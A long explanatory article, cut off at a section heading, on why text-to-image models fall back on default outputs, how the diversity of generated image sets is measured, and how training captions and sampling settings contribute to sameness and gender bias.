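# Diversity and fairness in AI-generated images: why generators fall back on default outputs, and what checking and steering tools can do

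## Default outputs and the case for letting users check them

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. These models became widely known in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and people now use them in marketing, illustration and product design. A user can run the same prompt repeatedly and get a new picture each time, but the pictures often look much alike. Researchers worry about this sameness because it can leave some groups of people out of the pictures and gives designers little to choose from.

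*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of running the prompt "a picture of a car" ten times on SDXL Lightning, a fast model that anyone can download. The cars varied little in colour, model or surrounding landscape. Each picture showed what the user asked for, so any fault only appears when someone looks at the pictures together. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same prompt, "a photo of a car", 64 times on a model and on its accelerated version, and counted the colours. Both versions produced plausible cars, and only the counts showed that they leaned towards different colours.

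### From random noise to a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a large collection of captioned pictures and trains a neural network to estimate that noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the network as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, where $x_t$ is the picture with the noise of step $t$ added and $c$ is the caption after a separate program, the text encoder, has converted it into numbers. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared difference between its estimate and the true noise.

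Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The software uses the network to estimate how much of the image is noise given the prompt, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats. In Yin and colleagues' set-up, SDXL, a widely used open model, takes 30 of these steps, and most of its accelerated versions take four.

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which is set going by a number called the seed. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings reproduces the same picture, and changing the seed changes the picture. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the starting noise strongly influences colours and poses whatever the prompt. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows one prompt giving good pictures from some seeds and visibly worse ones from others.

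When a user runs one prompt ten times, only the seed changes, so all the variety in the ten pictures comes from the seed. Each picture is a draw from $p(x \mid c)$, the probability distribution over pictures $x$ that the model has learned for the prompt $c$. If a prompt for a car keeps producing nearly the same car, that distribution probably puts most of its weight on one kind of car.

### What a prompt leaves open

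The prompt "a car" doesn't specify a colour, but a colour photograph of a car has to show one. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on. Writers also leave out what seems obvious, such as that the man is wearing clothes. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which uses deliberately incomplete prompts, lists details a prompt can leave open, including gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, background, viewpoint and time of day.

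A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out features that the picture must have, so every prompt is underspecified to some degree. This differs slightly from ambiguity, where a prompt has two meanings. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) gives the example of "a picture of cricket", which could mean the insect or the game. The prompt "doctor talking to a nurse" has a clear meaning but doesn't specify the gender of either person.

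An attribute is a feature that can vary, such as colour, and a label is one of its possible values, such as red. The default output is the label that a model usually supplies when the prompt does not name one. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of a doctor who is always a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. It uses the term "attribute hallucination" for any attribute that the prompt does not imply. That seems too broad, because a picture has to have some label, so every picture of a doctor would contain a hallucination, including one of a woman in a green jumper. A default exists only as a pattern over many runs, which is why Yin and colleagues define defaults as distributions over the attributes that a prompt leaves open.

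A model that has a default may still be able to draw other things. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared what four models draw from plain prompts with what they draw on request. Plain prompts mostly produced passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, but some of the models could also draw a military plane, a glass table or a flying bird when asked. The simplest remedy, naming the desired attribute, therefore often works. When Yin and colleagues added a colour to their prompts, the colour difference between original and accelerated models fell by 74 to 90 per cent, depending on the pair. However, this remedy only helps with attributes the user thinks to name.

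Mode collapse concerns the picture as a whole. A mode is a peak in a distribution, an outcome that turns up more often than its neighbours. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses simple cases such as a subject seen from the side, which can face left or right and so has two modes. Mode collapse is the crowding of a model's outputs onto a few typical results, so that repeated samples look alike. (One contributor is guidance, a sampling technique that pushes pictures harder towards the prompt.)

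The term comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Diffusion models are generally less prone to it, according to *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026), though certain prompts still give highly similar pictures from independent seeds. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) apply the term more widely, to the "surprisingly little visual variation" they got by repeating fixed prompts on SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, two fast models. A model can also have a default without collapse. For example, its cars may be nearly all grey but still differ in make, angle and setting.

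### Model collapse, stereotyping and low quality

Model collapse is different from mode collapse. It is the degradation that occurs when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones, and rare cases are among the first to disappear. Model collapse can cause mode collapse, but a model trained only on human-made photographs may also return the same car ten times.

Stereotyping links a group to a role or style, so a set of images can be varied and still be stereotyped. If ten pictures of "doctor talking to a nurse" each show a male doctor and a female nurse, the set has ten men and ten women, but every picture shows the stereotype.

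Objects can carry the same kind of link. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used five models to generate 8,000 pictures of eight everyday products, adding phrases such as "for men" or "for women" to most of the prompts. In their leading example, cars for men were black and cars for women were pink. Anyone who pooled the two batches would see some variety in colour but miss the pattern.

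To reduce stereotyping, the same researchers then added the words "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for three of the models. Differences between the groups shrank by 31 per cent on average. Flux.2 Pro's pictures also became more varied, but those of GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image became more uniform. The overall change in uniformity was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for a trade-off, but it suggests that a developer can reduce stereotyping and end up with more uniform pictures.

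A uniform set of images may harm nobody. The wooden tables in the study by Teotia and colleagues don't associate any group of people with a role, and a user who wants an ordinary table in an ordinary living room loses nothing by getting one.

Sameness is a different problem from low quality, which is a fault in a single picture, such as a missing wheel, and good models have it too. Of the four models that Teotia and colleagues tested, the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) scored highest for variety on plain prompts, at 0.815, where 1 means perfectly balanced labels. It scored lowest for drawing what the researchers requested, at 0.299. The largest (12 billion parameters) scored 0.785 for variety and 0.326 for following requests. These gaps are small and the models differ in more than size, but the results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

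Image generators can follow a prompt accurately and still produce stereotypes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) scored four models on neutrally worded prompts. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 per cent of its pictures and also had the highest bias score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, although the other three scored nearly as high.

Poor quality can be mistaken for variety. In tests by Choi and colleagues, SDXL looked like one of the more varied models, but they found that 56 per cent of its pictures broke the instruction to show one product and no people.

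### The argument for user-side tools

Since defaults show up only in sets, somebody has to inspect sets to find them. Verification, in this context, means checking which labels a set of images contains and in what shares. It has nothing to do with detecting fakes. Steering means changing the prompt, the sampling or the model so that the next set moves towards the shares that someone wants. Michelessa and colleagues built a tool, Varif.ai, for both jobs, and their case for it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

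1. Image generators fall back on typical outputs.
2. This under-represents minority attributes and narrows the range of ideas that users get.
3. Automatic diversification, in which software adds variety without consulting the user, cannot know which variety a given user needs.
4. Users can judge and correct a set if they can see its make-up.
5. **Thus:** users need tools for checking and steering whole sets of images.

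Given the studies above, the claim about typical outputs looks the safest, if it is read as a tendency whose strength depends on the model and the prompt. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which evaluated diversity in text-to-image models, also found that substantial shortcomings remained despite years of attention from researchers and the press.

Chance partly explains why minorities are missing from sets of generated images. If a label belongs to 5 per cent of cases and a model reproduces that share exactly, a set of ten pictures will lack the label about 60 per cent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). If a default pushes the share down to 1 per cent, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. So a small set will often leave out a minority even when the model reproduces its real share, and ten pictures are too few to establish that a model is at fault. Showing whether the absence harms anyone,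 or deprives a designer of a good idea, requires separate evidence about people.

Discussing automatic methods, Michelessa and colleagues argue that what counts as diverse depends on the user's needs and perception. An advertiser selling a red car wants every car red and the landscapes varied, while a teacher covering the history of motoring wants cars from many decades, and both may type the same words. The researchers' own comparison gives this some support: prompts diversified by a language model produced more varied sets than most users managed, but did worse at matching the attributes users cared about.

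*Beyond Overcorrection* adds that diversification methods often introduce variety that does not fit the context, especially for historically or culturally specific prompts. Part of that problem seems fixable without the user's help, since the balance was better in the same evaluation when the prompt-rewriting software took context into account. Software can infer a good deal about who belongs in the picture from the word "pope", but a user who sells red cars would have to steer the output by specifying the color, since software cannot infer it from the word "car".

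The claim about users' judgement is the easiest of the four to challenge. It holds only if the tool labels the pictures correctly, the user thinks of the attribute that matters, and the correction takes effect in the next set. Michelessa and colleagues themselves report that some participants lacked the knowledge or the goals to diversify effectively without guidance.

Other researchers would put the burden on developers. Hutchinson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a system should answer an ambiguous prompt with a varied set of images, an approach they named "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". A user who asked for "a boss" would see many different people without having to request them. Choi and colleagues found that a debiasing phrase made two models' outputs more uniform, and concluded that changing the prompt is not enough on its own. They suggested rebalancing the training data and taking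 diversity into account in fine-tuning.

There is a good reason to improve the defaults for how groups of people are depicted, because a stereotyped picture mostly harms people other than the one who made it. A user with a deadline has little incentive to check the ethnic make-up of ten pictures of doctors, and a better default would reach users who never check anything. But a developer who removes one default has to choose another distribution to replace it, and Hutchinson and colleagues describe deciding what range of possibilities a varied set should represent as an unsolved challenge. That choice is hardest to make for designers, whose idea of useful variety may change from one project to the next.

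The rival view also challenges the conclusion that users need tools for checking and steering. If all four premises are true, such tools would help users, but the claim that users need them requires a further premise, that developers cannot or will not fix the defaults themselves.

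## How the diversity of a set of images is measured

Suppose someone runs the prompt "a doctor" ten times and labels one attribute of each image, the doctor's workplace. Eight doctors are in a hospital, one is in a clinic, one is in a laboratory, and none are in an ambulance or a patient's home, so the split across the five possible labels is 8, 1, 1, 0, 0. The set looks repetitive, but comparing two models or checking whether a change has helped requires a number. Researchers get one by counting labels, by measuring how far apart the images are without labelling them, or by comparing the images with a reference collection. These approaches can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

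### Counting labels

The standard summary of a count is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pictures with label $v$, and a label with no pictures adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when every picture has the same label and rises as the split becomes more even. In the doctor example, the hospital adds 0.26 bits and the clinic and the laboratory add 0.33 each, for a total of 0.92 bits.

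The highest possible entropy depends on the number of labels. With five labels, it is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. For the doctors, it is $0.92 / 2.32 \approx 0.40$.

That score depends heavily on which labels are on the list. If the list had left out ambulances and patients' homes, the same ten pictures would score 0.58. If it had instead included five more workplaces that appeared in none of the pictures, they would score 0.28. Entropy also doesn't depend on which label is most common, so eight doctors in ambulances would score the same as eight in hospitals.

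An equal split is not always what someone wants, and a divergence measures the distance from any target distribution instead. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $q_v$ is the target share of label $v$:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

A perfect match gives 0. If the target is an equal split, every $q_v$ is 0.2 and the doctors' divergence from it is $0.8 \log_2 4 + 2 \times 0.1 \log_2 0.5 = 1.40$ bits. Michelessa and colleagues used the inverse of this divergence to score how closely people's sets matched a requested mix. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping $p$ and $q$ here gives infinity, because the target includes ambulances and the set has none.

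Total variation distance is easier to read. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the doctors it is 0.6, which means that six of the ten pictures would have to show a different workplace to make the split equal.

These measures usually take one attribute at a time, so they miss links between attributes. For example, a set with five men in hospitals and five women in clinics is evenly split by gender and between the two workplaces, so measuring each attribute separately would not show that they are linked.

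### What ten pictures can prove

A small set can look unbalanced by chance. If a generator gives each of the five workplaces exactly a 20 per cent share, the chance that a particular workplace is missing from ten pictures is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. Adding this up for all five gives 0.54, and correcting for sets that lack more than one lowers the figure to 0.48. A perfectly balanced generator therefore leaves out at least one workplace in about half of all sets of ten, and the average normalised entropy of sets this size is about 0.85 rather than 1.

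Detecting smaller groups takes larger sets of images. A group that makes up 5 per cent of a generator's output is absent from about 60 per cent of sets of ten, as calculated earlier, and a set needs 59 pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. For the balanced generator, 21 pictures give a 95 per cent chance of including all five labels.

Ten pictures are still enough to reveal a strong default. A balanced generator would put eight or more doctors in the same workplace in only about one set in 2,600, so the split in the example is good evidence that this generator isn't balanced. The two empty labels are much weaker evidence, because a generator that put 5 per cent of doctors in ambulances and 5 per cent in patients' homes would still produce neither in 35 per cent of sets.

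### GRADE and the twelve models

Counting by hand is slow. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, automated it with GPT-4o, a model that can read both text and images. For a concept such as a cookie, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes six prompts that mention a cookie without describing it. Three use familiar settings, such as Christmas festivities, and three use odd ones, such as a volcano crater. The image model under test makes 100 pictures from each.
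2. GPT-4o proposes questions about attributes, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and a list of possible answers to each. There are about four questions per concept.
3. GPT-4o looks at each picture, answers the questions and matches its answers to the list. Pictures that fit no answer drop out of the count.
4. The software computes the normalised entropy of the answers to each question, then averages over all questions and concepts.

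The researchers applied this to 100 everyday concepts and 12 models, which required 720,000 images. They calculated entropy for each prompt separately and for the six prompts pooled.

| Model (most to least diverse) | Each prompt separately | Six prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| SD-1.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| SD-1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| SD-2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.47 | 0.62 |
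| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SD-3 (2B) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The averages don't show how much scores vary between attributes, with many individual scores near the top or bottom of the scale. In one of the paper's examples, 98 per cent of the cookies were round. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 on "a princess at a children's party", because the princess was consistently white and wore a dress and tiara.

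Rassin and colleagues define a default behaviour as one value appearing at least 80 per cent of the time, so the ten doctors just qualify. Between 39 and 56 per cent of the pooled distributions met this definition, depending on the model. A distribution that meets it can still have fairly high entropy. For a yes-or-no attribute, an 80–20 split has a normalised entropy of 0.72.

To test the labelling, the researchers showed each picture in a sample of 1,000 to three human raters. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 90.2 per cent of the time, and in a second test on the shapes of 1,800 cakes it agreed 92.8 per cent of the time. The raters identified attributes in single pictures, so these figures support the labels but don't show that people would see a set scoring 0.64 as more varied than one scoring 0.47.

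Larger models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.7 between size and diversity. Rassin and colleagues make no causal claim about this, because they had only 12 models, which also differed in training data and architecture. They found another pattern that complicates the comparison: the more often a model's pictures fitted none of the listed answers, usually because the requested object was missing, the more diverse the model was. Some of the older models' variety may therefore go along with poor prompt-following. (The researchers also tested whether the sameness came from training data.)

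All 12 models came out in 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. DIMCIM, the 2025 benchmark by Teotia and colleagues, added the comparison described earlier between what models draw by default and what they can draw on request. It doesn't assign each picture a single label. A vision-language model estimates the probability that the picture shows, say, a wooden table, and then does the same for a glass one and so on. The score for an attribute value $a$ is its average probability minus the average for its rivals:

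$$S(a) = \bar{s}(a) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} \bar{s}(a')$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average over the pictures and $k$ is the number of values. The "Can-It" metric is the average of $S(a)$ when the prompt asks for $a$. The "Does-It" metric uses plain prompts and is 1 minus the average absolute value of $S(a)$.

The Does-It scale has a narrower range than it appears to. With perfect labelling, the ten doctors would score 0.70, and even ten doctors all in hospitals would score 0.60. In general, the lowest possible score with $k$ values is $1 - 2/k$. The four models' scores of 0.785 to 0.815 are therefore further from balance than they seem, and the small gaps between them may also matter more.

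DIMCIM also revealed cases where models didn't follow explicit instructions about an attribute. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced birds with closed wings from plain prompts but struggled to do so when the prompt specified closed wings. All four models drew blankets and pillows on beds even when the prompt excluded them. Teotia and colleagues removed captions about people, so the benchmark covers only objects and animals, and its scores don't measure how models depict people such as doctors.

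### Spread in an embedding space

Label counts only cover attributes that a person or a language model has listed. The alternative is to convert each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Each picture is then a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and diversity is how far the points spread out. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, is a popular source of embeddings.

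The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of pictures from the same prompt. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) uses this formula for a prompt with $m$ pictures, and then averages over prompts:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(z_i, z_j)\bigr)$$

The cosine of two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ is 1 when they point in the same direction. A crude embedding might map all pictures of the same workplace to one vector and pictures of different workplaces to vectors at right angles, whose cosine is 0. The ten doctors form 45 pairs, 17 of which have different workplaces, so their average distance is 0.38. An even split of two doctors per workplace would score 0.89.

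The Vendi Score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct pictures. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, write it as follows:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k\Bigr)$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of pictures. In the crude embedding they are the label shares, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the Vendi Score is the label entropy on a different scale. The ten doctors are equivalent to about 1.9 distinct pictures, and the even split to 5.

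Michelessa and colleagues used a measure called span. It is the 95th percentile of the distances between the embeddings $z$ and their mean $\bar{z}$:

$$\mathrm{span}(z) = \mathrm{percentile}_{95\%}\, \lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert$$

They chose span because participants in an earlier study mostly thought of diversity as coverage. They topped up each participant's collection to 50 images to make the estimate more precise.

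In the crude embedding, the lopsided set of doctor pictures has a higher span (1.21) than the even split (0.89). Eight of the lopsided set's pictures are in hospitals, so the mean lies close to the hospital point and far from the clinic and the laboratory, and the 95th percentile reflects those outlying pictures. Span therefore measures how far the unusual pictures are from the mean and depends little on how many there are. A real embedding is less tidy, but a higher span is still not evidence of a fairer mix. In Michelessa and colleagues' own trial, participants who worked to exact, uneven targets matched those targets more closely, but their span did not rise significantly.

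A broader objection applies to all embedding distances, which combine different aspects of similarity in proportions that nobody chose. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) points out that similarity is ambiguous until someone names the aspect to compare, such as a cow's colour, its pose or the background. Two pictures of a bottle that differ only in its colour will have very similar embeddings, as Rassin and colleagues note, but colour may be what a designer wanted to vary.

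### Comparison with reference images

To check whether a set resembles the real world, which neither labels nor spread can show, researchers compare the embeddings of generated pictures with those of a collection of real ones. The most common measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), summarises each collection by the average of its embeddings and how they vary together, then calculates the distance between the two summaries. FID mixes quality with diversity, since blurred pictures and repetitive pictures both make it worse. Recall is meant to isolate diversity by measuring the share of real pictures whose embeddings are close to those of generated pictures.

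*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports practical problems with both FID and recall. FID needs about 50,000 pictures for a reliable estimate, so it can't be used to assess a set of ten pictures of doctors. Recall reached only about 0.8 when the researchers tested it on real photographs from every class in the reference collection, which should have scored a perfect 1.

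Their alternative, the Image Retrieval Score, finds the closest reference picture to each generated one and then counts how many different reference pictures this process retrieves:

$$\mathrm{IRS} = \frac{N_{\text{learned}}}{N_{\text{train}}}$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of reference pictures, which normally come from the model's training data, and $N_{\text{learned}}$ is the number of those retrieved at least once. If the reference collection had one picture of a doctor in each of the five workplaces, the ten generated pictures would retrieve three of those five, for a score of 0.6.

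The score depends on how many pictures the model has made, so Dombrowski and colleagues also estimate the limit it would approach as the model made more. They find the total number of retrievable reference pictures that would make the observed number of repeats most likely. Similarly, someone who rolled a supposedly 1,000-sided die 1,000 times and saw only ten results would conclude that it has about ten sides. Embeddings fail to retrieve some reference pictures even when the queries are real photographs, so the researchers divide the result by the score for real photographs.

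On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, none of the tested models reached more than 77 per cent of the diversity of the training data. These models draw a requested class and don't read written prompts, so this limit doesn't apply directly to text-to-image models. The estimate also treats a model as equally likely to make any picture it can make. It can therefore count pictures that a model rarely makes as ones it can't make, which may explain part of the shortfall.

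Larger models did better in this test. Within one family, the score rose from 46 per cent for the smallest model to 77 per cent for the second largest. This seems to contradict the result from Rassin and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. A larger model may well reproduce more of its training pictures when someone requests every class in turn, and still give the same kind of cookie whenever the prompt is vague. Size alone probably doesn't make a model less diverse.

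The result also depends on the reference set. In a small text-to-image test, Dombrowski and colleagues built a reference set of people in various jobs, half male and half female, then prompted the DeepFloyd model without naming a gender. The generated pictures scored only about 50 per cent of the reference set's diversity, the same as a set showing a single gender would. A reference set of photographs from a real hospital would have set a different standard.

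Rassin and colleagues tested whether two older measures, FID and recall, would detect the same differences as their own. They replaced entropy with the total variation distance from a training collection and compared the results with FID and recall for three models. The correlation was between 0 and 0.12 for FID and between −0.15 and −0.20 for recall. Recall should rise as the distance falls, so a negative correlation is expected, but this one is very weak. A developer who tracks only FID could miss a large change in the share of round cookies.

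### Measurements of current models

Most of the newest results come from embedding measures. Khanuja and colleagues collected 405 requests for variation, such as different "dog breeds", from people who had seen a model's plain output, and measured how much sets of four plain pictures varied in the requested respect. The Vendi Score, rescaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), was 0.12 for Qwen-Image-2512, 0.14 for FLUX.2 [klein], and 0.20 and 0.21 for two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. A score of 0.12 means that four pictures from Qwen-Image amounted to about 1.4 distinct ones. People tend to ask for whatever they found lacking, so these scores probably understate how much the pictures varied in other ways.

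In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 150 abstract Chinese concepts, such as loyalty and freedom. Each model made three pictures per concept from a prompt that named only the concept. GPT Image 2 conveyed the meaning best, with 90.4 per cent of its pictures passing, but its pictures were also the most alike. It repeatedly drew marriage as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight.

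The researchers also had a vision-language model describe the central metaphor in each picture, and measured how much the descriptions differed. For 112 of the 150 concepts, GPT Image 2 was below the overall median for both image and metaphor diversity. Other models showed what Wang and colleagues call pseudo-diversity, where the style and composition change but the metaphor stays the same. This happened in 31.3 per cent of cases for NextStep-1.1, which had one of the highest image distances, so an embedding measure alone would have made it look much more inventive than it was. Three pictures are too few to judge a model on any one concept, but the averages over 150 concepts are more reliable.

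Pictures from weaker models vary partly because some fail to convey the intended concept. Qwen-Image's pictures had the largest average distance between them, 0.297, but only 12.7 per cent conveyed the concept. *VIF-Bench* (2026) ran each instruction five times and found a similar pattern. As the tasks became more complex, the average CLIP distance between Nano Banana Pro's outputs rose from 0.078 to 0.216, while its score for following the instructions fell from 7.74 to 6.48.

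Good models may therefore look repetitive partly because they make fewer mistakes, but Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that this is not the whole reason. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image conveyed the concept in 79.6 per cent of its pictures, nearly as many as GPT Image 2, but its average distance was 0.246, compared with 0.173 for GPT Image 2.

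## Training captions and guidance as causes of sameness

Generated pictures look alike partly because the captions in the training data tie a short prompt to the typical case. Guidance, the sampling technique that pushes pictures harder towards the prompt, also contributes.

### What people leave out of captions

People usually caption a photograph of a yellow banana "banana", but they are more likely to mention the colour if the banana is green. Linguists call this habit of leaving out obvious details "reporting bias". Rassin and colleagues saw signs of it in LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images that developers used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion. When they sampled 100 captions that named an object but not a given attribute, the pictures typically had that attribute in common. For example, the bananas were typically yellow.

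Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 banana photographs show yellow bananas and 20 show green ones, and that people name the colour in the captions for 5 per cent of the yellow bananas and 75 per cent of the green ones. That leaves 76 yellow bananas and 5 green ones with no colour in the caption, so 94 per cent of these bananas are yellow, compared with 80 per cent of the full set. Because training fits the network to the pictures that accompany each caption, a model that copied its data perfectly would draw a yellow banana 94 per cent of the time for the prompt "a banana", though it could still draw a green one on request.

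To test whether models copy their data in this way, Rassin and colleagues chose 50 combinations of an object and an attribute, such as cookies and their shape. They used GPT-4o to select LAION captions that mentioned the object itself (not a cookie cutter, for example) and neither stated nor implied the attribute. "A classic chocolate chip cookie" was excluded because it implies a round cookie. They kept up to 150 captions per concept, generated 20 images from each caption (up to 3,000 per concept), and compared the labels in the generated images with those in the original photographs. They also made the comparison with new prompts from outside LAION.

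| Model | Prompts | Entropy of model's pictures | Entropy of LAION photographs | Correlation of label shares | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1.1 | LAION captions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| SD-1.1 | New | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| SD-1.4 | LAION captions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| SD-1.4 | New | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| SD-2.1 | LAION captions | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
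| SD-2.1 | New | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

With LAION captions as prompts, the distances were only 0.10 to 0.13, and chance accounts for some of that. With five equally common labels, a random set of 150 photographs would differ from the distribution it came from by about 0.065 on average. The distances were larger for new prompts but still fairly small.

This is good evidence that these models reproduce the pictures whose captions leave the attribute out. It is weaker evidence that reporting bias causes the sameness, because the researchers didn't compare those pictures with pictures whose captions name the attribute. Most bananas are yellow, and a model would learn that even from captions that always named the colour. A more direct test would be to train one model on the original captions and another on captions that name the attribute.

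The test also covers only early Stable Diffusion models, which were about as varied as their data. SD-3 and FLUX.1-dev both scored 0.47 in the same researchers' ranking. If they had simply copied similar web photographs, they should have scored around 0.6, so either their training data was different or something else narrowed their output.

Captions have also changed since then. *i1* (2026), for instance, an openly published recipe for training a text-to-image model, uses several captions for each image, written by a vision-language model. Such captions probably name many colours and shapes that a person would leave out, which ought to weaken reporting bias. But users still type "a banana", and it is hard to predict how a model will handle a prompt much shorter than its training captions.

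### Do models amplify the bias in their data?

Reporting bias can make a model look more biased than its training data even when it reproduces that data accurately. This matters for a long-running dispute about bias amplification, the claim that models exaggerate the imbalances in their training data.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures per occupation from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared the share of women with that in LAION photographs whose captions mentioned the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training photographs, amplification is the increase in distance from an even split:

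$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training photographs and 10 per cent of those that Stable Diffusion generated, so the generated images amplified the imbalance, moving 15 percentage points further from an even split. In training photographs whose captions included a word that indicated gender, 40 per cent of the engineers were women, compared with 10 per cent in the rest, the same share as in the generated images. Captions for mechanics show the reporting bias behind this difference. Of the captions for female mechanics, 68 per cent stated the gender, compared with 30 per cent of those for male mechanics.

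The researchers then made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways. The average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell each time:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 |
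| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words as prompts | 2.05 |

Besides gender, captions and prompts can also differ in what a word refers to. LAION captions containing "president" often refer to the president of a company or club, whereas the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced images of heads of state. Choosing captions worded more like the prompt removes some of these mismatches.

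The figure of 0.68 slightly understates the model's amplification. More than half of the captions stated a gender, and Stable Diffusion followed them about 98 per cent of the time, which left little room for amplification. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words seem a fairer estimate for prompts that leave gender open. Both figures differed significantly from zero, so some amplification remained.

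A user who types "engineer" gets one woman in ten whichever comparison is right. The correction matters more to developers, because it suggests that they should work on the captions. Seshadri and colleagues proposed rewriting the captions to resemble the prompts people use. Others often cite their finding without its qualification. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the engineer figures as an example of amplification, although the original study used them to show how a simple comparison can mislead.

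Later studies have not settled the dispute, partly because they measure different things. In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) reported that text-to-image models amplify gender bias and that the diffusion process contributes to it. However, they measured how bias grows from text to image inside the system, so their result could hold even for a model whose images are about as biased as its training data.

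Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the perceived gender of people in almost all of a 400-million-image version of LAION. For many social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in LAION's photographs with the share in images generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit between the two shares explained 63 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' gender balance across categories.

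That is strong evidence that the data shapes the output, but it doesn't show how much of the bias the model merely copied. If a model doubled the imbalance in every category, a straight line would still fit perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained part could come from amplification or from subtler patterns in the data. They also counted captions with and without gender words together, so their comparison still has the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified.

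Whether a model amplifies or reduces the bias in its training data may depend on how it is sampled. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and changed only the sampling settings. Some of the models had been trained on deliberately biased datasets, including a set of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The output was less biased than the training data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, and more biased with strong guidance.

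Roos and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and increased the number of denoising steps. The share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so women became about four times rarer. A score for picture quality levelled off early, while the share of men was still rising. The researchers suspect that numerical errors from taking few steps push some pictures off the most common path. They didn't calculate the share of male lawyers in the training data, so the experiment shows that bias depends on the number of steps, but it doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias in that data.

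### How guidance works

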